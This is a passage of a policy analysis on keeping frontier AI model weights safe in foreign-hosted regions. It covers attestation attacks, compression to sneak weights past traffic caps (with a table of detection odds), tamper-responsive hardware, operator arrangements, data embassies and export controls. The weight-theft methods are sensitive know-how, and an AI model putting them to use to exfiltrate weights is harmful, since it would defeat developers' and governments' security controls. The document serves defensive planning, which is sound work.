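None of these researchers extracted a frontier model's weights from a working region. They attacked main memory, but the weights are in the GPUs most of the time. A host might not need to touch the GPUs, because it could try to obtain the key instead.

The host would first copy the encrypted files from a drive. It would then use a stolen attestation key to make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the developer's key service would send that machine the decryption key. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the central part of this attack. They ran GPU workloads without any protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check by presenting another computer's report as their own.

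Chuang and colleagues suggest that the key service should accept only processors on a list of individual chips known to be in secure places. This is a good precaution because it would make a key stolen from a server elsewhere useless. It helps less against a host with access to the building, who can choose to steal the key from a chip on the list.

Attestation also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without tampering with anything at the developer's site. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one, because the protocol checks what software is running but not where (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

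Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a way for an operator's software to read protected memory on AMD servers or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data from inside AMD processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's 2021 EPYC Milan processors. Chipmakers can often fix software flaws with updates, but a root secret built into the chip is harder to replace, so a developer should probably refuse to release keys to Milan processors.

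There are reasons not to overreact. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. Some AI servers have their main memory soldered to the board, so these interposers wouldn't fit. Google's and Amazon's own AI chips have had much less public testing, so it is unclear whether they are stronger or whether fewer people have tried to break them.

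A state could easily match what a university team can do with a few hundred dollars of parts. Confidential computing is still worth using because it stops administrators from casually copying the weights and forces the host to do something deliberate and risky to get them. But a developer shouldn't rely on it against a government that has physical access to the same machines for years.

Jain and colleagues propose making stolen data harder to use, with software that shuffles the model's layout in GPU memory so that someone who records the raw contents gets fragments. The software slowed their test models very little. But they describe its aim as making an attack more difficult, not keeping the weights secret, and it fails if the attacker controls the operating system. A government that already has the fragments can also take its time reassembling them.

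### Limits on outbound traffic

A model's answers are far smaller than its weights, so an ordinary region can cap outbound data, as the SL5 draft does for its enclaves, without inconveniencing most customers. Someone who breaks in from abroad then risks detection each day of the transfer.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues show in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that this protection is weaker than it looks. A thief can compress a model much more heavily than usual, because the compressed copy doesn't need to be fast enough to use, and repair the damage later with some extra training. On a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, the researchers achieved about 16-fold compression with a 1.6% loss of accuracy on a standard knowledge test. They suggest that larger models may compress even better, perhaps 100-fold or more.

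Dividing the amount of data by the amount a thief can hide in each day's traffic gives the time the theft takes. If the daily chance of detection is *p* and the theft takes *T* days, the chance of success is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies this to an invented case with one terabyte of weights, one gigabyte of hidden traffic a day and a 1% daily chance of detection.

| Compression | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
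|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 16-fold | 63 | 53% |
| 100-fold | 10 | 90% |

Compression therefore turns a nearly hopeless theft into a likely one, unless the developer tightens the cap or gets better at detection.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to someone in the building. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker "is not a physical insider" and so can't copy the weights to a USB drive. A drive that writes a gigabyte a second could store the whole terabyte in about 17 minutes, without compression or network traffic. The equipment that enforces the cap is also in the building, where the host can try to bypass it.

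A cap doesn't protect the key either. Officials who have already taken an encrypted drive need only its 32-byte key to unlock it, and a key that short can be copied by hand onto paper.

Traffic limits are still worth having, because most attackers aren't in the building. They also slow down a host that can't access the storage. In deciding whether to approve a region, though, reviewers should count them as protection against hackers and remote administrators, but as almost no protection against the host.

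Brown and colleagues also tested watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that identify a stolen copy, and found them cheap and effective. A developer could put a different mark in each country's copy to learn where a leaked model came from, which might deter a host from sharing or selling the weights. Watermarks would do little about an intelligence service that runs the model in secret, because the developer would never see the copy.

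### Hardware that erases its keys

Tamper-responsive hardware destroys the secrets it stores when someone tries to open it. Banks have used it for decades in the sealed modules that protect their encryption keys. A typical module has a fine mesh of wires around the electronics and a battery to keep the sensors working. If someone drills through the mesh, the module wipes its keys. The highest level of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for such modules, requires a protective envelope that responds to attempts to break in from any direction.

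In a data centre, tamper sensors could keep the host from accessing the weights secretly. The host could still open a machine, but the weights would be erased and the developer would notice. However, a rack that technicians open for repairs is much harder to seal than a module the size of a book. Every false alarm would take machines out of service, and each repair would need a procedure for disarming the sensors, which the host could try to exploit.

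Putting only the keys in a sealed module doesn't protect the weights, because the weights have to leave the module to reach the chips. The mesh needs to cover the places where the weights are readable, including GPU memory.

Hardware that can protect model weights from a host with physical access is not yet on the market. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon, where attackers can try to read a chip. But this seems to concern AMD's Versal line of reprogrammable chips, not the accelerators that run large models. More than 20 leaders and experts, asked for *AI Security Priorities* what the field most needs, ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, which suggests they don't consider either problem solved.

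### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes designing the whole building to keep the weights inside. The site is meant to reach SL5 while still answering requests, and RAND says operators could build one today with proven technology. RAND is more optimistic than in 2024, when it judged SL5 out of reach, but nobody seems to have built such a site yet.

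The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so that breaking into the part that handles requests doesn't give access to the weights. Some of the parts are connected by data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction, for example because they have a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. The most important components do as little as possible, and engineers use formal methods (mathematical proofs) to check that they do nothing else.

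RAND acknowledges that this design makes the site awkward to run, because it limits outside connections, fixes the software and restricts physical access. A commercial provider that updates its serving software every week and adds a new model every few months would find these restrictions very hard to work under. If technicians can't come in freely, the operator probably also has to install spare chips and leave broken ones in place. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and doesn't suggest that it would suit most customers.

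Data diodes and proofs work against attackers who come through the network, whoever they are. But restricted physical access works only if the people at the door can refuse entry, and a private company operating abroad usually can't refuse the host country's police. A site built abroad to RAND's design would therefore protect the weights well from other countries' spies but much less well from the host government. The developer would still need hardware that erases the weights if someone gets past the physical access controls.

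### When the developer loses a site

The loss of a data center reveals little about whether anyone has taken the weights stored there, as the Iranian strikes on three AWS sites in March 2026 show. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says two of the sites were in the UAE and that AWS was still reporting disruption in September. The disruption made it obvious that the sites had stopped working properly, but it couldn't show whether someone had copied anything beforehand or carried a drive out of the wreckage.

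After a strike, firefighters, engineers and salvage crews may all enter a building whose cameras and electronic locks have no power. If the drives are encrypted and the keys are held abroad, the developer can tolerate some missing drives. Otherwise, it has to account for every drive, which it may not be able to do.

Machines that survive are a bigger worry, because someone could fit an interposer during the confusion and the operator might then return the server to service with fresh keys. The same risk follows any unexplained power cut or fire alarm, including one the host arranged. The safest policy is to have the key service refuse every machine from an affected hall until people the developer trusts have inspected it, and to retire any machine they can't vouch for.

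The UAE is revising the plan for its 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The campus was originally planned as a single site of 26 square kilometres, but the later phases will probably consist of data centres spread across the country. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

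Spreading the campus out and building halls underground would make it harder for Iran to interrupt the service. Spreading it out could also make the weights slightly easier to steal, because each additional building would have its own guards and technicians. An underground hall has fewer entrances to watch, but the host still controls them. The UAE's national security adviser also controls G42, the company running the site, so a developer would have to consider the operator as well as the building's physical protection.

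## Choosing who operates the region

The operator employs the people who can log in to the machines, so the choice of operator also determines which governments can pressure those people. It also affects whether the developer can withdraw its model after a dispute with the host, and whether the customer can keep using the model after a dispute with the developer.

Companies sell four main arrangements, and the table gives the usual answers for each, though contracts vary. "Keys" here means the keys that decrypt the weights. Sovereign clouds put data, staff or operations under the control of the customer's own country or a company there. Their sellers usually use "keys" to mean the keys to the customer's data, which the customer can hold while the developer holds the keys to the weights.

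| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | Who administers | Who can be ordered by whom | Who can cut off whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or its usual cloud | Either company, often from abroad | Their own staff, often in several countries | Home government orders the companies; host orders whoever is on site | Either company can cut off the customer, and so can either government |
| Separate local subsidiary | The subsidiary, unless the developer insists otherwise | The subsidiary's local staff | Host orders the subsidiary; home government orders the parent | The subsidiary can carry on without the parent, at least for a while |
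| Locally owned company with licensed technology | The local company, unless the developer insists otherwise | The local company's staff | Host orders the operator; home government orders the licensor and the developer | The licensor can stop updates; the operator can keep running what it has |
| Customer's own premises | The vendor if connected; someone or something on site if not | The vendor, a partner or the customer | Host orders the customer; home government orders the vendor | The customer can shut out the vendor; the vendor can't switch off a disconnected copy |

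The choice may be narrow in practice. Richardson and colleagues compared American and Chinese operators and found only American ones in 26 countries, only Chinese ones in eight and both in five. A developer that won't use a Chinese operator may have to choose between an American cloud and a local company that has never run a frontier model.

### The developer or its usual cloud

Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the Claude Platform, while AWS operates the version on Bedrock, which Anthropic recommends to customers with strict regional requirements. AWS therefore runs the model for the customers most likely to ask for hosting in a particular country.

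A developer that relies on a cloud provider has to trust the provider's leaders as well as its technicians, since a senior manager who wanted a copy of the weights could send someone to the machines. Cloud companies try to rule this out by design. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS's goal that the infrastructure operator should be unable to access AI data, including model weights. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the Nitro System, the specialised hardware and software underneath its servers, leaves AWS staff with no technical means to access a customer's workload. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design, and AWS has written the controls into its service terms.

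That protects well against one dishonest administrator but less well against AWS as a company, because AWS designs Nitro and writes its updates, and a design review doesn't stop someone who can open the machines.

If an American developer uses an American cloud, both companies have the same home government. The host government can still give orders to anyone on site, but administrators abroad can refuse them, and the developer can stop releasing keys. This is usually the safest of the four arrangements for the weights alone, but it is the least attractive to a customer who worries about the US government.

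### A subsidiary with local staff

Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026 and has committed €7.8 billion to it. A German parent company owns three German subsidiaries, one that employs the operating staff, one that owns the infrastructure and one that holds the security certificates. Amazon says the advisory board has three Amazon employees and two independent members, all EU citizens living in the EU.

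Only EU residents working in the EU can run the cloud day to day or enter its data centres, and AWS is gradually moving to EU citizens only. AWS says the cloud has no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU. Before the launch, Amazon said that some of the European staff would have their own access to a copy of the source code so they could keep the service running if they were cut off.

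This makes an American order harder to carry out, but Amazon still owns the German companies, so the CLOUD Act can still reach their data. A court could order Amazon to produce a file, and the German directors could refuse because German law forbids it. There seems to be no public ruling on what would happen next. AWS says that since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. That is reassuring about ordinary criminal requests, but it can't show what a determined administration would do.

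The staffing rule is a problem for a developer's weights because it rules out pairing a local technician with an approver on another continent. An operator could pair a technician in Germany with an approver in Ireland. That would help against a demand from German authorities alone, but less if European police forces cooperated.

A key service abroad is also hard to reconcile with a European cloud's promise of independence. If the developer in California has to renew a permission every hour for the weights to run, the cloud depends critically on a service outside the EU. Removing that dependency, so that nobody outside Europe can stop the model, would deprive the developer of its best response to a raid.

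### A local company with licensed technology

Some customers want little or no foreign ownership. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, sells Microsoft's cloud technology in France. Delos Cloud, owned by SAP, sells it to German public bodies, and S3NS, controlled by Thales, sells Google's technology in France. In each case the American company supplies the software and its updates, while the local company runs the machines.

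French certification rules explain much of this structure. The version of the SecNumCloud standard that S3NS met in December 2025 limits each non-EU shareholder to 24% of a provider and all non-EU shareholders together to 39%. It also calls for the provider to be able to operate without outside control. An American company therefore can't meet the standard by opening a subsidiary.

The developer's home government has no direct power over such an operator's staff unless the operator also does business in that country, but it can still order the licensor to stop sending updates. In April 2025 Microsoft partly addressed this risk by promising to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court ever forced it to suspend service.

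Microsoft gives up fairly little by making that promise, because a cloud's software is only useful with a great deal of machinery and expertise around it. A developer making the same promise for a frontier model would have to leave a spare copy of the weights, and a way to decrypt them, with another company in another country, which is the loss it is trying to avoid.

The host government also has to deal with only one company, and a secrecy order would override any promise the company had made in its contract to warn the developer. Unlike a subsidiary, a local operator has no parent company abroad whose lawyers might hear of the order and object.

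The United States has itself demanded an arrangement of this kind. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American business or see the app banned. In January 2026 ByteDance handed the business to a new joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. The venture retrains TikTok's recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle, which is also an investor, hosts it. The US government was worried about Chinese influence over Americans, much as the French government worries about American influence. Its solution also put a foreign developer's valuable system under local control.

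### Apple's iCloud in Guizhou

The fullest public account of a state-linked operator concerns customer data. China's cybersecurity law took effect in June 2017. The next month, Apple announced that it would build a data centre in Guizhou province with Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), which the provincial government owned. On 28 February 2018, GCBD took over iCloud for accounts registered in mainland China. The new terms let both companies access everything users stored and share it with each other, within the law. Users who objected could close their accounts.

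Apple had kept the encryption keys in the United States, so Chinese police who wanted the contents of an account had to go through the American legal system. Reuters reported in February 2018 that Apple would also move the keys for Chinese accounts to China, where officials could use the Chinese legal system instead.

Apple replied that it had argued against applying the rules to iCloud and lost. It said that ending the service would have given customers a worse experience and less privacy, that Apple alone would control the keys, and that it had built no backdoors.

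In May 2021 *The New York Times* reported, based on internal documents and interviews with current and former Apple employees, that state employees physically managed the computers and that the keys were in the same data centres as the data. Outside China, Apple kept such keys in hardware modules made by Thales, but China wouldn't approve those, so Apple designed its own.

The newspaper also reported that GCBD had become the legal owner of the data. Chinese officials could then send their demands to GCBD, and Apple believed this shielded it from an American law against giving users' content to Chinese police. In the three years before the cybersecurity law, Apple gave the Chinese authorities no iCloud contents and challenged 42 requests. In the three years after, it provided contents in nine cases and challenged three.

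Apple said it had never compromised its users' security in China or anywhere else. It said that it still controlled the keys, that its encryption in China was more advanced than in other countries, and that some of the newspaper's information was out of date.

The investigation didn't document officials taking data without Apple's knowledge. Apple's claim to control the keys is also compatible with what the newspaper found, because Apple's software can control when a key is used even if the device holding it is in somebody else's building. A developer negotiating a similar deal should therefore find out where the keys are physically kept, as well as who formally controls them.

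Apple had a new operator in place about nine months after the new law, and it already had a large business in China to lose. A developer can refuse such terms much more easily before it has local customers.

### On the customer's own premises

Until December 2026, Claude ran only in data centres that cloud companies controlled. On 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run it in their own buildings through AWS AI Factories. The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Amazon says AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic, but the announcement doesn't list them.

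The promise that AWS staff can't see inside the machines protects the customer from AWS. The developer also has to worry about the customer, who owns the building and employs the guards. Amazon also lets customers share a factory with others they trust, such as the agencies in a national AI programme.

Amazon says the organisations looking to install Claude this way include the Turkish bank Akbank and the oil company Petrobras. Brazil's government controls Petrobras, so that customer would not be fully independent of the host state. In November, AWS offered no way to confine the recent Claude models to Turkey or Brazil, so a sale to one customer could bring those weights to a country where the developer never approved a region. Whoever approves regions should also review these sales.

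Some customers go further and use a disconnected system. Google Distributed Cloud has an air-gapped version, which never connects to the internet or to Google. Google, a partner or the customer can operate it. Google has sold Gemini on this version since August 2025 and relies partly on confidential computing to protect the model.

A disconnected site can't contact a key service abroad, so both the keys and the system that checks the machines before releasing those keys have to be on site. Google could build in an expiry date, but the software would have to rely on a clock that the customer controls. Google would also get no alert if somebody started taking the machines apart. Disconnection therefore protects customers best against a cut-off, but leaves developers most exposed to a host willing to spend a long time trying to extract the weights.

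Disconnected models make more sense where the host is also the developer's home government. Microsoft built an isolated GPT-4 service for American intelligence agencies in 2024, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. Neither arrangement gave another government power over the weights. A French developer that did the same at Los Alamos would take a much larger risk, because its weights would be held by a foreign government.

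### Which closed models each offer carries

A label such as "sovereign" is weak evidence of whether a region holds weights worth stealing. The entries below cover closed frontier models. Buyers should confirm each entry, because catalogues change every few weeks.

| Offer | Operator | Closed frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's German subsidiaries | Apparently none |
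| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini's joint venture | None publicly confirmed |
| Delos Cloud | SAP's subsidiary | OpenAI service planned for 2026; models not publicly confirmed |
| S3NS | Thales's subsidiary | None publicly confirmed |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Google, a partner or the customer | Gemini |
| AWS AI Factories | AWS, on the customer's premises | Claude Opus; Claude Fable in some regions |

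The sovereign cloud in Brandenburg offers AI models. Fröhlich and Söldner, in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, report that Amazon planned to add its own Nova 2 Lite, a closed but fairly small model, and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. In September it added Google's Gemma 4, which 최 (2026), in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*, describes as the first open-weight family there. Requests to Gemma stay in the German region. None of these announcements mentions Claude. AWS's *Supported foundation models in Amazon Bedrock* doesn't show whether Claude is available there, because in May it listed no sovereign-cloud location for any model, including Amazon's own.

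SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany" in September 2025. They planned to launch it on Delos in 2026, using machines that run Microsoft's technology and 4,000 GPUs for AI work.

Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku for the AI Factories, with Fable in a limited number of regions. He describes Akbank as already using the service, but Amazon says only that Akbank is looking to use it.

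The strongest closed models seem to have reached customers' own buildings before the locally owned clouds. One explanation is that developers care more about who runs the machines than who owns the building. AWS still operates Anthropic's model in an AI Factory, and Google designed both Gemini and the system that holds it. But the locally owned clouds are also young and short of chips, so the pattern should not be attributed to security alone.

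### Why customers want this anyway

Customers have two fears about foreign operators: that a foreign government will read their data, and that it will cut off their service.

The best-known statement on the first came from Microsoft. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. The rapporteur asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux said he couldn't guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He also said that Microsoft contests orders it considers unfounded and tries to redirect orders to the customer.

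Any American cloud company's lawyer would have had to give much the same answer, though critics treated it as a confession. The answer confirms that the legal power exists, but it is weak evidence of how often anyone uses it. For a ministry holding health records, the existence of the power may be reason enough for concern, because the ministry cannot check whether a secret order has arrived and must answer to its own citizens if one does.

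More evidence supports the second fear. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

In June 2026, the US government issued an order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting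 Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*).

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, though a close ally, paid for its own system, Galileo. They argue that the possibility of denial is enough to make allies build duplicate systems, because nobody fully believes an assurance.

Some customers are already changing providers. Airbus is moving 70 of its roughly 900 applications from AWS to Scaleway, a French provider, under a contract worth more than €50 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop*. The French developer Mistral is marketing to customers with the same concern. In *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, it says that every company and country should control the models it uses and choose where they run.

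### Where the two aims conflict

A developer can do much to address the first fear while keeping custody of the weights. The customer can hold the keys to its stored data, the service can avoid recording prompts, and the hardware can stop the operator's staff from reading them. These measures don't protect against an order to redesign the system, but they leave much less data to hand over under an ordinary order.

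The fear of a cut-off is different, because if the developer can refuse to supply a key, its home government can make it refuse. If a copy can keep running despite an American order, the developer also can't withdraw it after a break-in at the site.

If the software needs fresh permission every hour, an order in Washington could cut off the customer's service within an hour. If permission lasts 60 days, the customer has two months to find another supplier, but a host that openly seizes the building also has two months with machines that still hold readable weights. The longer period adds less risk when the host works in secret, because the developer wouldn't know to refuse renewal. A developer that fears secret theft more than an open raid could therefore offer several weeks at fairly little extra risk.

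An order like the one in June could cover even a local copy. A European operator that ignored the order might escape an American court, but it would still need American chips, updates and the next model. Local custody therefore gives the customer time more than independence, while the developer may lose custody permanently.

A local open-weight model is often a better answer. The customer uses the closed model from wherever the developer is willing to run it and switches to the open one if something goes wrong, so nobody has to hand over a secret. The drawback is that the open model is less capable, and the gap can be large for some work. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 evaluation by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. In 41 tests that required exploiting software flaws, Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models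 did so in about 20 on average. That difference would matter to a customer who needs AI to look for weaknesses in its own network, but probably not to one who needs it to draft letters.

If a customer still insists on a closed model that nobody abroad can turn off, the developer should treat the request as a request to transfer the weights. It might agree for an older model but refuse for its newest.

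### What the European rules restrict

In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which uses eight criteria to score companies bidding to supply EU institutions. The first tender it covers is worth up to €180 million.

| Criterion | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control, including ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
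| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

Each criterion also has levels from 0 to 4. At level 2, EU law applies and authorities can enforce it, but important foreign dependencies remain. Level 4 means complete EU control with no critical dependencies outside the EU. A buyer can set a minimum level for each criterion and reject any bid that falls below it.

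The AI criterion measures how far the supplier develops, trains and hosts its models under EU control. An American model loses points for where its developer trained it. Handing the weights to a European operator would recover only some of those points, so a better score is a poor reason for a developer to give up custody.

Broader legislation has moved slowly. Early drafts of an EU cloud security certificate would have reserved the top level for providers with European headquarters and protection from foreign law. A 2024 draft dropped those conditions after member states disagreed, and the EU still hadn't adopted the certificate in early 2026. The Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, partly to set common rules for public purchases, then postponed it more than once. The Parliament and the member states have to agree on any such act, which often takes more than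 a year. A developer planning a European region should therefore check the act's progress but probably needn't wait for it.

The criteria restrict who may sell to certain public buyers, but none of these measures regulates who may hold a foreign developer's weights. An American company can keep its own weights in Frankfurt, run them with its own staff and sell to any willing private customer. At the higher levels, as under the French certificate, the seller must be a European-controlled company. To serve a ministry, a foreign developer may therefore have to accept a new custodian for its weights, even if it already has a region in the same city.

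## Securing commitments from the host and home governments

The host government makes the law that applies to the machines, whoever runs them. A developer can ask that government to promise not to use its powers on the weights. The developer's own government can also forbid transfers of the weights, which might give the company a reason to refuse a demand for them. Governments have made commitments of both kinds, but most concern public records or chips, so it isn't obvious whether they would cover a model.

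### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that an agreement or statute places under another country's law. Estonia, where cyberattacks knocked out banks, newspapers and government websites in 2007, set up the first one. In June 2017 it signed an agreement to keep some of its most important records in Luxembourg. Of these, ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) lists the land, population and business registers and the state gazette. With these records abroad, the government could continue to work from outside Estonia if the country were occupied or its data centres were destroyed.

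Luxembourg agreed to treat the site as inviolable, in the spirit of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty on embassies. The Convention bars the host's officials from entering an embassy without permission and from searching or requisitioning what is inside. A developer would value the same promise for its weights.

But Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg doesn't help a company, because it is between two states and protects records that one of them keeps in order to govern. If an Estonian AI company rented a neighbouring data hall, ordinary Luxembourg law would apply there. International law also gives states much less immunity when they act commercially, for example by selling a model's answers to banks.

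Estonia might put a model in its data embassy in Luxembourg to run public services. The developer would then have some protection from Luxembourg, but Estonia would control the hall where the weights are stored. That could be acceptable if Estonia were the developer's home country, but an American developer would have to worry about two foreign governments instead of one.

Bahrain's approach is closer to what a company needs. A 2018 decree allows foreign law to apply to designated cloud environments inside Bahrain, once the authorities approve each provider. The decree covers cloud services for foreign parties in general, not only states.

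### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia has proposed the most detailed version. Its communications regulator consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, points out that the draft mentions AI only in its title and is about hosting foreign data. The law would create three kinds of hub.

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law governs what is inside |
|---|---|---|
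| Private | A foreign government | That government's, with immunities like an embassy's |
| Extended | A company that Saudi Arabia approves, hosting for a foreign country | That country's |
| Virtual | A local service provider | That of the customer's home country, if Saudi Arabia approves it |

Only the last two would help a developer much. In a virtual hub, courts in the customer's home country could order the provider to disclose or preserve the customer's content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders.

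Which country's law governs the weights depends on who counts as the customer. If an American developer rents machines in a virtual hub, the weights are its content and American law should govern them. Being the customer would help the developer in this case, although under American communications law, being a cloud company's customer makes the developer's weights easier to demand. If the cloud company sells a German bank access to the model, the bank is the customer, and it is unclear whether German law, American law or neither would govern the weights.

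The exceptions are wide. Saudi officials could enter even a private hub to deal with a fire or a national emergency. A fire exception is reasonable, and the 1963 treaty on consulates has one, although the embassy treaty doesn't. But a host could use a false alarm to get someone to the machines. For virtual hubs, the authorities could also step in when a foreign order threatened the kingdom's "vital interests". A government that considers AI essential to its future could interpret that phrase broadly.

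The Saudi cabinet could end an arrangement for national security reasons, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Some of the privileges would then continue for a transition period so that customers could move their data out. This is one of the most useful parts of the draft for a developer, who would have time to wipe the machines while officials still had to stay out.

The proposal was still a draft in late August 2026, and *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, by the law firm CMS, lists it as not in force. A developer planning a Saudi region should treat it as a sign of what the government might agree to in a negotiation.

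### Whether a legal promise can replace control of the building

G42, the Emirati company behind the Abu Dhabi campus, already offers a framework called Digital Embassies, in which two governments agree in advance whose law covers a system. Its cloud business, Core42, then applies the chosen country's rules on access, security and auditing through a product called Greenshield.

This is marketing aimed at governments that want to run AI abroad. The model's developer isn't a party to the agreement between the governments. A promise that Emirati officials will keep out depends partly on the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42.

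The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a more general framework in May 2026. It divides the negotiation into political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. According to ComplexDiscovery, it would have the parties log every request the host makes for access or disclosure, and let an independent body, such as a joint commission, review the log. It also calls for confidential computing and a rehearsed plan for leaving. The log would be a good control on officials who request access openly, but it wouldn't record an official who got in by posing as a repairman.

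*Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) describes the data embassy as a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control. On this view, a data embassy is only as strong as its treaty, the host's stability and the goodwill of the companies that run the equipment. Even Estonia's relied on foreign suppliers such as Microsoft and Dell EMC. Nighat also argues that countries copying Estonia often lack what made its embassy work, including decades of investment in digital government and EU law that applied to both parties.

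Real embassies are a useful test of whether a host government will keep a promise not to enter, because states have relied on that promise for centuries. The law has been fairly effective at preventing open entry. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, lived in Ecuador's London embassy for almost seven years, and British police arrested him there in April 2019 only after Ecuador invited them in. But there are exceptions. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito to seize a former vice-president, and Mexico broke off relations.

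The law has been poor protection against secret access. In the 1980s the United States found that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices throughout the concrete structure of its new Moscow embassy, even though the Soviet Union had promised to respect embassy premises when it signed the Vienna Convention.

Nighat is right about the threat that matters most for weights, a host acting secretly while the machines run. But a good agreement would still be worth having because it would remove the legal basis for a secret order to the operator. A technician who refused to help would be obeying the law instead of breaking it. Officials would have to act illegally, which some governments avoid and most find riskier.

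### The American licence for weights

The home government's usual tool is export control. Under American rules, sending controlled technology to a server abroad counts as an export, so a licence requirement for weights would apply directly to hosting them in a new region.

The United States briefly had such a requirement. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, in its last week, in January 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than almost any model then on sale had used. It exempted models with public weights, and closed models less powerful than the best public ones. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies had a broad exception.

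On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it. There is therefore almost no practical evidence of whether the licence for weights protected the weights.

Part of the old text seems to have survived. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Commerce Department rule of July 2026, notes that the regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips, though the department enforces it only for some destinations. A developer's lawyers should check whether the entry for weights also remains, because officials can start enforcing an existing rule much faster than they can write a new one.

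### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

Without the Diffusion Rule, the US government influenced Gulf data centres mainly through older rules that still required a licence for each sale of advanced chips. The government can attach conditions to a licence, and the buyer must accept them to get the chips.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that export licences limited China's ability to use Gulf data centres remotely. The department also pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, but had received only a first batch by July 2026.

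The department doesn't seem to have published the conditions in full, so it is hard to say how much they protected weights. They governed access to the chips. Rules on who may rent or enter a data hall incidentally protect a model inside it, but they don't bar the host government from accessing the model.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026, the US Commerce Department moved the UAE out of two restricted country groups and into Country Group A:5, which contains many of America's closest allies. The better treatment that comes with this move applies only to approved recipients.

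| Recipient in the UAE | What it can get without a licence |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry | Advanced chips, plus many military and dual-use items |
| G42 and Core42 | Advanced chips, until 6 April 2027 unless the department acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Advanced chips, plus many military and dual-use items |
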